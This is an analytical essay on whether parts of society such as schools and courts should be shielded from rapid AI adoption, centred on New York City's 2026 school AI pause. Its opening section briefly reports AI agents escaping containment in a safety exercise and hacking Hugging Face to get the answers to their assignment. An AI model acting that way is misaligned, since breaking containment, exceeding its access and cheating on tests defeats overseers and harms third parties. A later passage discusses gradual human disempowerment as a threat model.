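# Should some parts of society be deliberately shielded from fast AI-driven change?

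## What it means to shield a part of society from AI

On September 2, 2026, New York City barred nearly 600,000 public school students, from preschool through eighth grade, from using generative AI at school for one year. A coalition of students, educators, parents, officials and outside experts will study the effects during that year and recommend what to do next, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

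A domain is a part of social life with its own purpose and rules, such as schools, courts or elections. A shield is any deliberate rule that keeps AI out of a domain, or slows its entry, more than ordinary safety rules would. Requiring a classroom chatbot to protect children's data is an ordinary safety rule, but forbidding ten-year-olds to use the chatbot even if it protects their data perfectly is a shield. Some shields are permanent. A moratorium is a ban meant to be temporary, with a date or condition for review. New York's pause is a moratorium, which Mayor Zohran Mamdani calls "a finite one-year policy" in the NYC Mayor's Office's transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026).

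A shield can also be narrower than a ban. A reserved decision is one that only a human may make, even if AI helps with the work around it. Assistive use means using AI for supporting work, such as translation, search or drafting, while a human decides. New York's rules for teachers include both. Hidalgo (2026) explains in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* that teachers may use AI to plan lessons, translate and write messages, but not to grade, decide who moves up a grade or graduates, or counsel a student in crisis.

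The line between helping and deciding is blurry, as European law shows. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, in *Recital 61* (2024), reserves the final decision in court for a human and treats chores such as anonymizing judgments as harmless. Yet the Act's list of high-risk systems, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, includes software that helps a judge research the facts and the law. Such research is a typical assistive use, but the legislators still thought it could sway a case. The test in *Recital 53*, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya prints it, is whether the system affects the substance of a decision and so its outcome. A summary that leaves out one witness could do so even though a judge signs the ruling.

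### What AI does at the end of 2026

The legal definition of AI that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Recital 53* covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes software for scoring loan applicants, which has existed for decades. Most of the current argument is about two newer things.

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. In classrooms this mostly means chatbots and tutors that respond to prompts, as Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) describes them. With an AI agent, the user sets a goal and the software pursues it by looking things up, writing and running programs, operating other software and checking the results, often with nobody watching each step. Agents can also work in large groups, sometimes in ways their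 makers did not intend. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment.

People now use AI routinely, often without choosing to. Some open a chatbot on purpose, while others use products and services that have AI built in. Mamdani's examples in the NYC Mayor's Office transcript range from maps and email to washing machines and visits to the doctor. AI is also used in decisions about people. Rotenberg (2026), who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists employment, credit, housing, public benefits, education and political participation as areas where AI systems already affect who gets access. Even the people in charge of a domain often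 don't know how much AI is used in it. Chalkbeat reported that New York officials admitted to having little hard data on AI use in their own schools while they were switching off AI features in 38 programs that classrooms already used.

### Slowing AI, making it safe, and keeping it out

People often run together three policies that have different targets.

Slowing the development of AI means restraining the companies that build it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, which he describes, according to Axios, as an artificial mind smarter than any human and beyond human control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had launched a statement with a similar demand in October 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The full text,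 which Hardin (2026) gives in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, would keep the prohibition in place until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", so consent matters there too. But if either measure became law, a school district could still buy the chatbots already on sale, whereas New York's pause does not limit what AI companies can train.

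Product-safety regulation sets a standard and allows any product that meets it. The EU's AI Act mostly works this way. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* traces the Act's approach to product-safety and data-protection legislation, and points out that it does not directly address many problems specific to government, such as what legal basis an authority needs before it automates a decision, or how officials can give reasons for an opaque system's decision. Courts and elections are both on the Act's high-risk list, which puts duties on suppliers and users but does not bar a supplier who fulfills them from providing AI to the courts.

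Shielding a part of society from AI means keeping AI out even when it works well, which product regulation does not usually do. If a vendor proves that its tutoring program is accurate, private and free of bias, that satisfies a product rule, but a shield might still keep the program out. The two can overlap, since a safety law can contain outright bans. Rotenberg wants more of these "red lines", including one against fully automated decisions where human judgment and due process are required. No amount of testing would lift a ban like that, so in practice it is a shield inside a safety law.

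The idea of shielding parts of society from AI is decades old. In 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, conceded that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might sometimes get them right. "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks," he wrote, because they would reach their answers on grounds no human being should be willing to accept (quoted in Berry, *The Limits of Computation*, 2023). But he went on to say that since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). The first argument supports a permanent shield, while the second supports one only until machines are wise enough.

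New York's officials also mixed different kinds of reasons. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels said that no app could replicate a child's struggle with a hard problem, which would be a reason to refuse even an excellent app. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for younger students, apart from research sponsored by companies with a stake. One good independent study would answer that objection. Another, separate reason for a moratorium can be that people have not yet understood the change or agreed to it, even if nothing is wrong with the technology.

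### Understanding and consent

Understanding might mean only knowing that AI is in use, which a disclosure rule can ensure. Parents in New York wanted to know more than that. In a statement from the New York City Department of Education (2026), the parent representative Thomas Sheppard said that the community did not fully understand how AI works, what data it collects, or how that data is used and protected. A vendor could in principle explain these things, but no vendor can yet say how ten years of AI use would affect a school or a generation of students.

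Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, builds his account of consent around that last kind of ignorance. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to assess its benefits and risks, and treats its introduction as an experiment on society. The facts a rational person would want before agreeing may simply not exist. His answer is to bring the technology in gradually, watch what happens, and be ready to stop. That sits awkwardly with a complete shield, because a school system with no AI in it can learn about AI in schools only from somebody else's. (New York is running limited pilots in its high schools alongside the pause.)

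*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that AI can present people with what looks like a momentous choice while weakening the capacities they need to make one. If so, asking people afterwards whether they are content is a poor test of consent. Students who have always written with AI, for example, may approve of it partly because they never learned to write any other way.

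Individual consent is the most familiar form of agreement, and medical research is the usual model. Researchers tell participants the aims, procedures, risks and benefits of a study, and in nearly all studies participants can withdraw at any time, as Kane (2026) explains in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*. This model works badly for a technology that changes a whole institution. Van de Poel points out that it may be impossible to identify everyone affected, and that if it were possible, each person would hold a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. A single parent, for example, could block a school district's use of AI. Letting people opt out, on the other hand, protects them too little. In Raconteur's *Can we opt out of GenAI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier asks what it means to opt out of a technology that other people use to interact with you.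 A voter can decline to use a chatbot and still receive fundraising emails that a campaign wrote with one. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* adds that people who agree to AI's use of their data agree to an open-ended range of uses, and may have no real way to withdraw their consent.

Collective consent gives the decision to a body that answers to the public. The idea that such consent makes power legitimate is old, and *Disconsents* (Pozen and Levinson, 2026) cites the Declaration of Independence and the Federalist Papers for it. Van de Poel applies it to technology, requiring approval by "democratically legitimized bodies". Because a majority might impose unacceptable sacrifices on a few, he also requires that the people in the experiment have a say in how it runs and be able to leave it, and that vulnerable people get extra protection or be kept out. The right to leave brings back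 part of the problem he was trying to avoid, since a student cannot easily withdraw from the way a whole class is taught.

It can also be unclear which body speaks for the public. In June 2026, 29 of the 51 members of New York's City Council sent the mayor a letter asking for an immediate pause on AI in schools, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. The letter is decent evidence that consent was missing, but it was not binding, and the mayor and chancellor were the ones who acted. The problem is worse for elections, because the legislators who would decide on AI in campaigns are themselves candidates.

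The ability to contest a change matters once the change has been made. Rotenberg argues that an explanation nobody can challenge does little to protect anyone. Procedurally, he wants people to know when an automated system is in use, to have the relevant information and to be able to reach a human decision-maker. Substantively, he wants a way to change the outcome, correct the error and hold somebody responsible. He doubts that individuals can do this alone, and looks to courts, regulators and ombudspersons. According to Berry, Weizenbaum had already warned in 1972 that there is no basis for challenging a machine's output once no human is responsible for it.

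The power to contest a decision is much weaker than the power to contest a change. A student may get a machine's grade overturned while the machine goes on grading everybody else. *The Right to AI* (2025) distinguishes an individual's claim to an explanation or an appeal from a collective power to shape an AI system's objectives, data and acceptable level of risk. *The urban right to AI* (2026) develops this idea for public space, and its requirements include disclosure, real power to participate, records that outsiders can audit, and recourse. The collective power is what matters for a shield, because it would let the people affected reopen the question of whether AI belongs in the domain at all. They should be able to reopen it in either direction, so that a parent who wants an AI tutor for a struggling child can also question who agreed to the ban.

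### The "AI-free sanctuaries" proposal

The law professor Antonio Pele made an early explicit case for shields in 2023 in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. He took the image of a sanctuary from Shoshana Zuboff, the critic of "surveillance capitalism", and his main worry was that people would lose the ability to think for themselves. The proposal has four provisional articles:

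- Everyone may opt out of AI support in sensitive areas of their own choosing, for as long as they decide.
- Opting out never carries an economic or social penalty.
- Everyone has a right to a final determination by a human.
- Public authorities, working with civil society and private actors, define especially sensitive areas, such as education and health, and groups, such as children, whom intrusive AI should reach only moderately or not at all.

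The opt-out is a form of individual consent, so it has the weakness Schneier describes. The ban on penalties is meant to make the opt-out real, but it implies that hospitals, banks and schools would each keep a human alternative running, and Pele does not say who would pay for one. The right to a human determination is a reserved decision on a very wide scale, but it does not prevent the human from approving whatever the software recommends.

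Only the article on sensitive areas would protect a whole domain, and it is the least finished. It does not specify which authority would draw the boundary, on what evidence or by what vote, or how anyone could challenge the result. It also does not define "moderate" exposure, and it has no provision for enforcement and no exit condition, meaning a date, finding or vote that would end or loosen the protection.

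Pele is unclear about how far AI should be kept out. He writes that the idea "does not imply the prohibition of AI systems", only stronger regulation of their uses, but he then calls for prohibiting AI-powered search engines and the AI analysis of faces in job interviews. He objected to the search engines because the technology was not ready, an objection that would no longer apply once it improved.

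*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) is stricter about government. It would categorically limit the use of AI by states and public institutions wherever that use intrudes on "the domain of conscience", and it draws on American court rulings about parental rights, church autonomy and compelled patriotic speech. Those rulings give the shield a stronger legal basis than Pele's articles have. Someone would still have to decide, for example, whether an AI reading tutor in a public school intrudes on a child's conscience.

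## The argument that AI changes institutions faster than people can judge it

The most general reason for a shield is about pace, and it does not depend on AI being harmful. It runs as follows:

1. AI can change how an institution works within a few years, or even months.
2. Judging the change takes people a roughly fixed amount of time, however fast the technology moves.
3. Some of the changes are hard or impossible to reverse.
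4. So a new practice may settle before the people who live under it have agreed to it.

If AI changes institutions faster than people can judge the changes, shielding institutions is one response. Helping people judge faster or making sure institutions can reverse the changes would also address the problem. The argument depends on the *same* change being both fast and hard to reverse, and examples often show only one of the two.

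### How quickly AI changes a practice

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), researchers at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, make the boldest case for the first premise. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The amount of work AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because models needed about a tenth as much computing power each year to do the same work, while the computing power available to run them grew about 2.5-fold. While AI does a tiny share of all research, this growth barely affects the total. But if the trend lasts until AI contributes as much as humans do, the total would grow about 13-fold in the following year. Progress would grow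 less than effort, since some fields depend on slow or expensive experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925, so that every interval shrinks to a tenth. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took 13 days in 1962, comes in late 1928 and lasts about 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "filled with far more risks".

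If technology advanced ten times faster and people also thought and talked ten times faster, the same history would happen sooner. Problems arise when only the technology speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent case, in which technology advances at its historical speed but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The missile crisis is an imperfect model for a school or a court, though, because Khrushchev set Kennedy's deadline, whereas nobody forces a school district to decide about chatbots within days. Some institutions do feel that they cannot wait. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which competition pushes organizations to adopt AI before they have weighed the drawbacks or asked why they want it. That fits companies and political campaigns better than trial courts,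 which rarely compete with one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not propose shields. They recommend, among other things, removing bureaucracy that makes it needlessly hard to use advanced AI in government, so someone could accept their whole argument about pace and still want AI in public offices sooner.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first premise for the settings where a shield would matter most. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organizations to use those products. They expect the last to take decades. They had compiled a list of about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, so that officials or companies can act on the prediction. Most used simple statistical techniques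 that are decades old, and none used the methods behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to safety. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor say this view would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so only figures on use could refute it. Theirs date from August 2024, when 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown since. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who use AI daily at work rose from 15 to 23 percent between April and November 2025, while the share who never do fell from 58 to 45 percent. That is quick for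 a change of habit, but these figures don't show whether any office has reorganized around AI.

Their list also covers systems an institution decides to buy, whereas generative AI often arrives through personal accounts and updates to software people already have, such as the programs in New York's classrooms. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute part of the slowness to regulation, including American rules on medical devices and the EU's AI Act. If AI spreads slowly in hospitals partly because of rules, that slowness is a poor reason to do without them.

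### How long judgment takes

Some of the time that judgment takes can be shortened. During the COVID pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A rule like that could be changed, but nobody can shorten the time that effects take to appear. Finding out whether eight-year-olds who learned to write with AI write well at fifteen takes seven years. People can read, argue and vote faster, but they usually make somewhat worse decisions when they do.

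Social theorists worried about this mismatch long before today's AI. In *Social Acceleration* (first published in German in 2005), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that technology, social change and the pace of everyday life speed each other up in modern societies. Democratic politics falls behind, he argues, because it takes time to hear people out and form a majority. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the American political theorist William Scheuerman argues that this acceleration affects the separation of powers, because pressure for quick answers favors executives, who can act at once, over legislatures, which are built to deliberate.

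New York's school pause fits Scheuerman's pattern, since City Council members could only ask for it, while the mayor and the chancellor could impose it. In this case, the faster branch of government acted to slow AI down. A shield can therefore come from the same hurried politics it is supposed to protect people from, and slowing a technology doesn't prove that anyone deliberated about the shield.

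AI may also help people judge changes faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building AI tools for establishing facts, negotiating deals and advising decision-makers, so that the tools are in wide use before the fastest changes come. A school board could already have AI summarize thousands of public comments overnight or analyze a pilot's data in an afternoon. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to slow decisions even when people have superintelligent advisers. Relying on AI to decide how far to rely on AI is also somewhat circular, and AI can't shorten the wait to see how the eight-year-olds are affected as they grow up.

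### When a study describes an old system

A simple ratio shows how far research can fall behind:

n = (time needed to study a system) / (time between new systems)

Suppose a trial of an AI system takes 24 months from start to publication, and a new leading model comes out every two months. When the results are published, the system tested will be 12 versions behind.

The figures are illustrative, but recent months make them look reasonable. Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported in early September, two days after New York announced its pause, that OpenAI's new model was reaching customers. By November 18, when the city's study year still had more than nine months left, GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two top-ranked models and Google had just released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to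 accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

The value of n depends heavily on what counts as a new system. *The Release Clock*, by the commentator Segreto, counts every flagship release from seven large AI companies. The research group Epoch AI lists only models that set a new record on its index, which combines many tests into one score. The gaps below for Google and for early 2026 are calculated from the number of releases, while the gaps for Epoch AI are calculated from its release dates.

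| What counts as a new system | Average gap | n for a 24-month study |
|---|---|---|
| The illustration above | 2 months | 12 |
| Record-setting models, September 2024 to April 2025 (Epoch AI) | 72 days | about 10 |
| Google's releases, autumn 2026 (Artificial Analysis) | about 16 days | about 45 |
| Flagships of seven companies, 2023 (Segreto) | 38 days | about 19 |
| Flagships of seven companies, 2025 (Segreto) | 14 days | about 52 |
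| Flagships of seven companies, first half of 2026 (Segreto) | about 8 days | about 90 |

The large number of model releases exaggerates the problem. Google's November model scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than the model before it, so a school that had studied the older model would have missed very little. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress.

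A more informative measure is how far the technology advances during a study. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leading model at the end of a two-year study would score about 28 points higher than the leading model at the start. For comparison, about 10 points separate OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 from its o3 of April 2025. Tests also become outdated quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models reach the top of the scale within months on evaluations designed to stay difficult for years.

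Findings about cost go out of date fastest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year, or 169-fold over a two-year trial. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls 75-fold a year just after models first reach a level of performance, but less than fivefold a year two years later. If a trial found that a brand-new kind of AI tutor was too expensive, that finding could be wrong by the time it was published. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and a school would also have to pay a teacher to supervise the tutor, whose salary is not falling.

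Other findings last much longer, especially those mainly about people. If children stop practicing composition because software drafts their essays, better software will not bring the practice back. If judges tend to accept whatever a program recommends, they may check a more accurate one even less. By contrast, a particular model's error rate, or a list of the questions it gets wrong, is of little use in predicting how its successor will perform.

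How often an institution replaces its software can matter more than how often new models are released. If a court kept one version for three years, n would be 24/36, which is less than 1, so the results of a two-year trial would still apply to the software in use. Researchers can also repeat part of a trial with a newer model to see whether the result holds. But a moratorium cannot sensibly last until someone finishes a long-term study of the latest model, because a newer one will be out by then.

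### What people cannot easily reverse

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change early, before anyone knows its effects well enough to tell what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The argument depends on whether people can learn a technology's effects before institutions reorganize around it. Suppose it takes five years to learn how AI tutors affect children. If schools take eight years to reorganize around the tutors, people have three years in which they know the effects and can still easily change course. If schools take four years, they reorganize a year before the effects are known. A shield is meant to delay the reorganization, but a complete shield also delays learning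 about the effects.

The history of electricity suggests that this window may be wider than the pace argument assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing Paul A. David, recount that for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric machinery did little for productivity. The gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. Owners could install an electric motor quickly and take it out again, but the rebuilding that made electricity permanent was slow. Schools that can still switch off the AI features in their software are at the same stage as a factory that had only installed a motor. If AI follows the same course in other institutions, the fast changes will mostly be reversible and the irreversible ones slow, so the third premise will not apply to the changes that the first describes.

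But this reply leaves out what happens to people in the meantime. A school can abandon a practice overnight, but children who spent third grade under it don't get that year back. A winning candidate takes office even if voters later learn how AI affected the campaign. The pace argument is strongest in these cases, because an institution can introduce a practice quickly and still do lasting harm to the people who go through it.

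Laws can be hard to reverse too. In *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, an interview recorded in February 2025, MacAskill gives the US Constitution as an example of a small group setting rules that later generations can barely change. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson argues against rushing to legislate because laws are hard to reverse. He says that from the printing press to video games, people have marveled at a new technology, then feared it, then passed laws that shut out experiments and protected established firms. He cites other scholars who describe lawmakers as caught between "reckless action" without enough facts and the "paralysis" of doing nothing, which is close to Collingridge's dilemma.

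Dickinson's best example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to target hackers who broke into government and financial systems, and a 1996 amendment extended it to practically any machine on the internet. Because the law punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", an employee who checked personal email at work could arguably be breaking it. The Supreme Court didn't narrow that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons. A badly worded ban on "AI" in schools could similarly end up covering ordinary word processors as AI becomes part of all of them.

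Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as the rules on fraud, negligence, contracts and due process, which judges can adapt case by case. That works when somebody has committed a legal wrong. But a school district where every child drafts essays with a chatbot may not have defrauded anyone or broken any contract, so parents who never agreed to the change would have little to bring before a judge. Dickinson's point about rigidity is harder to answer, and it favors shields that expire. MacAskill raises a similar idea for a different problem, the legal status of AI systems. The legal framework would have to end after two decades, so that people start again.

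Klowden and Tao argue that it is too late to debate AI before it spreads. They contrast AI, which is already everywhere, with stem cell research, which developed slowly enough for people to debate it before its wide use. Strict regulation now, they write, would mostly shut down good uses such as scientific research without getting rid of the wasteful or malicious ones. They give no evidence for this, but it is plausible because people with good intentions are more likely to obey a ban. The objection is weaker against shielding parts of society than against regulating AI in general, since keeping chatbots out of second grade does not stop a laboratory from using them. It still applies within a school, where a conscientious teacher may give up a useful translation tool while a student goes on cheating with a phone.

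### What the public thinks of the pace

In a late September 2026 AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities in both parties said it was too quick, though Democrats (76 percent) were more likely to say so than Republicans (54 percent).

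The result does not depend much on the wording or the pollster. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent said too quickly even though people could answer that they were not sure, as 16 percent did. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents gave the same answer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of the most advanced AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage.

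These polls are good evidence that the public has not embraced the current pace, but weaker evidence for shielding any particular part of society. Their questions are mostly about AI development across the whole country, and someone who thinks it is moving too fast can still want an AI system to check her mother's X-rays. In the AP-NORC survey, about half of adults also called promoting technological innovation extremely or very important.

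Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* is closer to the question because it reports a poll on the *use* of AI. Six in ten registered voters said that it was moving too quickly, and 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. At least a fifth of the voters must therefore have held both views.

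## Which parts of society are candidates, and why

Concern about the pace of AI doesn't by itself show which parts of society to shield. AI could transform weather forecasting faster than the public can follow, but hardly anyone would ask for a vote on it, because people want accurate forecasts and don't much care how they are made. High stakes are no reason for a shield either. Lives depend on hurricane warnings, which is a reason to use the most accurate method available.

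Someone who wants to shield courts, elections or schools therefore has to explain how they differ from weather forecasting. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. Does the value of the work lie partly in a human doing it?
2. Does the domain authorize or correct what happens in other domains?
3. Does it form the people who will later have to judge AI?
4. Would people lose a skill that is hard to rebuild?

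If the answer is yes, a better AI product would not change it, so it can be a reason to shield that part of society as well as a reason for a safety rule.

### When it matters that a human does the work

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a society distributes different goods for different reasons. Medical care should go to people who are ill, public office to people who are qualified, and luxuries to anyone who can pay for them. Injustice arises when an advantage in one sphere brings advantages in the others, as when a rich defendant buys a verdict. Walzer's main concern was money and political power, but his reasoning also applies to efficiency. A warehouse can adopt software because it is fast and cheap, but a court that lets software decide cases for the same reasons is applying a warehouse's standards to questions of guilt.

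This gives courts a claim to their own standards, but it does not show that only humans can meet them. A program that decided cases only on the law and the evidence would respect Walzer's boundary better than a judge whose decisions were affected by tiredness. Walzer also derives each sphere's standards from what members of a society understand the good in question to mean, and those understandings change. If people grew up with machine verdicts and came to see them as normal, his argument would give them little reason to object.

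Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment on grounds of equality. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make a decision should themselves be vulnerable to decisions of that kind. A juror who votes to convict someone of fraud could one day stand trial under the same law, so she judges knowing that she could have been the defendant. An AI system cannot go to prison and can never be a defendant. This argument does not depend on custom, or on the common claim that people catch errors machines miss, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect to weaken as machines improve.

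The idea of role reversal fits juries best. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the criminal jury as their main case, though they concede that role reversal was not, in any strong sense, the historical reason for having juries. The idea fits professional judges less well, because few are ever likely to face an eviction or a drug charge, though in principle they could.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises the deeper objection that role reversal matters because it serves other goals, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in another way. Suppose the goal is to stop judges from being harsh to people unlike themselves. A human judge may need the reminder that she could be the defendant. For an AI judge, legislators could cap the sentences it may impose, and auditors could check those sentences for bias.

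That works if trials exist only to produce good outcomes, but not if the state also owes its citizens judgment by an equal. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) takes the second view, arguing that role reversal makes room for mercy, which a humane legal system needs and which nobody can automate, even in principle. A program could shorten sentences in sympathetic cases, but measuring its error rates would not settle whether that was mercy. The answer depends on whether mercy is a kind of result or something one person grants to another whose place he might have been in.

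Even if Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right, their argument applies only to the act of judging. It is no reason to keep AI from translating testimony or scheduling hearings, so it supports reserving the decision for humans rather than banning AI from the courthouse.

### What keeps institutions answerable to people

Human participation might matter even in jobs where nobody cares who does the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and comply with the law. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate its people and give them rights. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens,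 and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments living on taxes from AI profits would do the same.

In this account, governments and companies could gradually stop needing people even if every AI system did what its operators asked. Human staff also restrain governments, because officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers and police officers can refuse an order. Replacing them with AI would reduce some corruption and delay, but it would also remove that restraint.

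This is a reason to look first at the parts of society that correct mistakes in the others. A court can stop an agency from using a faulty system, and voters can replace the legislators who approved it. While courts and elections work, people can undo many mistakes made elsewhere. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to police forces and armies, so anyone who accepts it for courts should probably want some reserved decisions there too.

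Kulveit and colleagues, however, include limits on AI in specific domains among the possible responses but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that give up the economic benefits of AI may lose power to countries that don't. Problems in one domain also spread to others, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying. And a domain can appear to be run by people while AI makes the important decisions. Even with a ban on AI-generated campaign ads, human voters might go on electing human politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

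Participation may not give people much protection. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people have run systems that seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that dependence on people limited how far such systems could go, because those that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that this forecast and similar ones assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while institutions still needed most of their staff, they would still depend largely on people.

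A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on the forecast. A society can tolerate more mistakes with AI in shops and laboratories if the courts and elections that could reverse them do not rely on the same technology.

### How an institution can decay while it keeps running

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI causes institutions to decline even when people use it as its designers intended. They say it erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from one another. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a whole field, such as medicine, as distinct from an organization, such as a particular hospital. On this definition, a hospital can treat as many patients as before while medicine as an institution declines.

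Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise because it seems good enough to replace human judgment and costs less. People who hand over a task stop practicing it. The institution also loses chances to pass on knowledge, such as when one employee takes over from another and adapts what she learns to new circumstances. When AI is wrong, the remaining staff have to find and fix the errors. Employees of the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, reported that the agency's AI system, Elsa, invented studies. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the institution suffers whether AI is right or wrong.

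That conclusion is too quick, because it counts only the costs in both cases and ignores the benefits. Hartzog and Silbey's evidence of lost skill is also weaker than their claim. They rely on a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into their work when they used generative AI. Someone who thinks less hard with a tool may still be able to do the job without it. Better evidence would come from watching people work unaided after a period of relying on AI. Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI rarely produces truly original ideas is also out of date, since AI has now proved famous open conjectures in mathematics.

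Hartzog and Silbey use "short-circuiting" decisions to mean removing the points at which somebody might reflect or object. In one of their examples, the tax agency demands $100,000 in back taxes but cannot say exactly how its AI system calculated the sum. The taxpayer cannot tell whether the rule is fair or would apply to a neighbor in the same position. An ordinary safety rule could solve much of this problem by requiring the agency to use a system that gives reasons a taxpayer can check.

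Society would still lose people who can refuse. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. One admirable refusal does not show that human discretion does more good than harm, since officials also use it to favor friends and punish enemies. But a society that removes discretion everywhere cannot restore it in an emergency.

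Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people by replacing conversations with colleagues, teachers and neighbors. Chatbots flatter their users and adapt to them, so people get less practice in dealing with anyone who disagrees. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the workers who had received some, 54 percent came to see the sender as less creative and 42 percent as less trustworthy. They also cite a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, in which half of students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Both surveys recorded opinions and did not measure changes in relationships. In a school, though, feeling less connected is itself a harm, because children often work hard for a teacher whose opinion matters to them.

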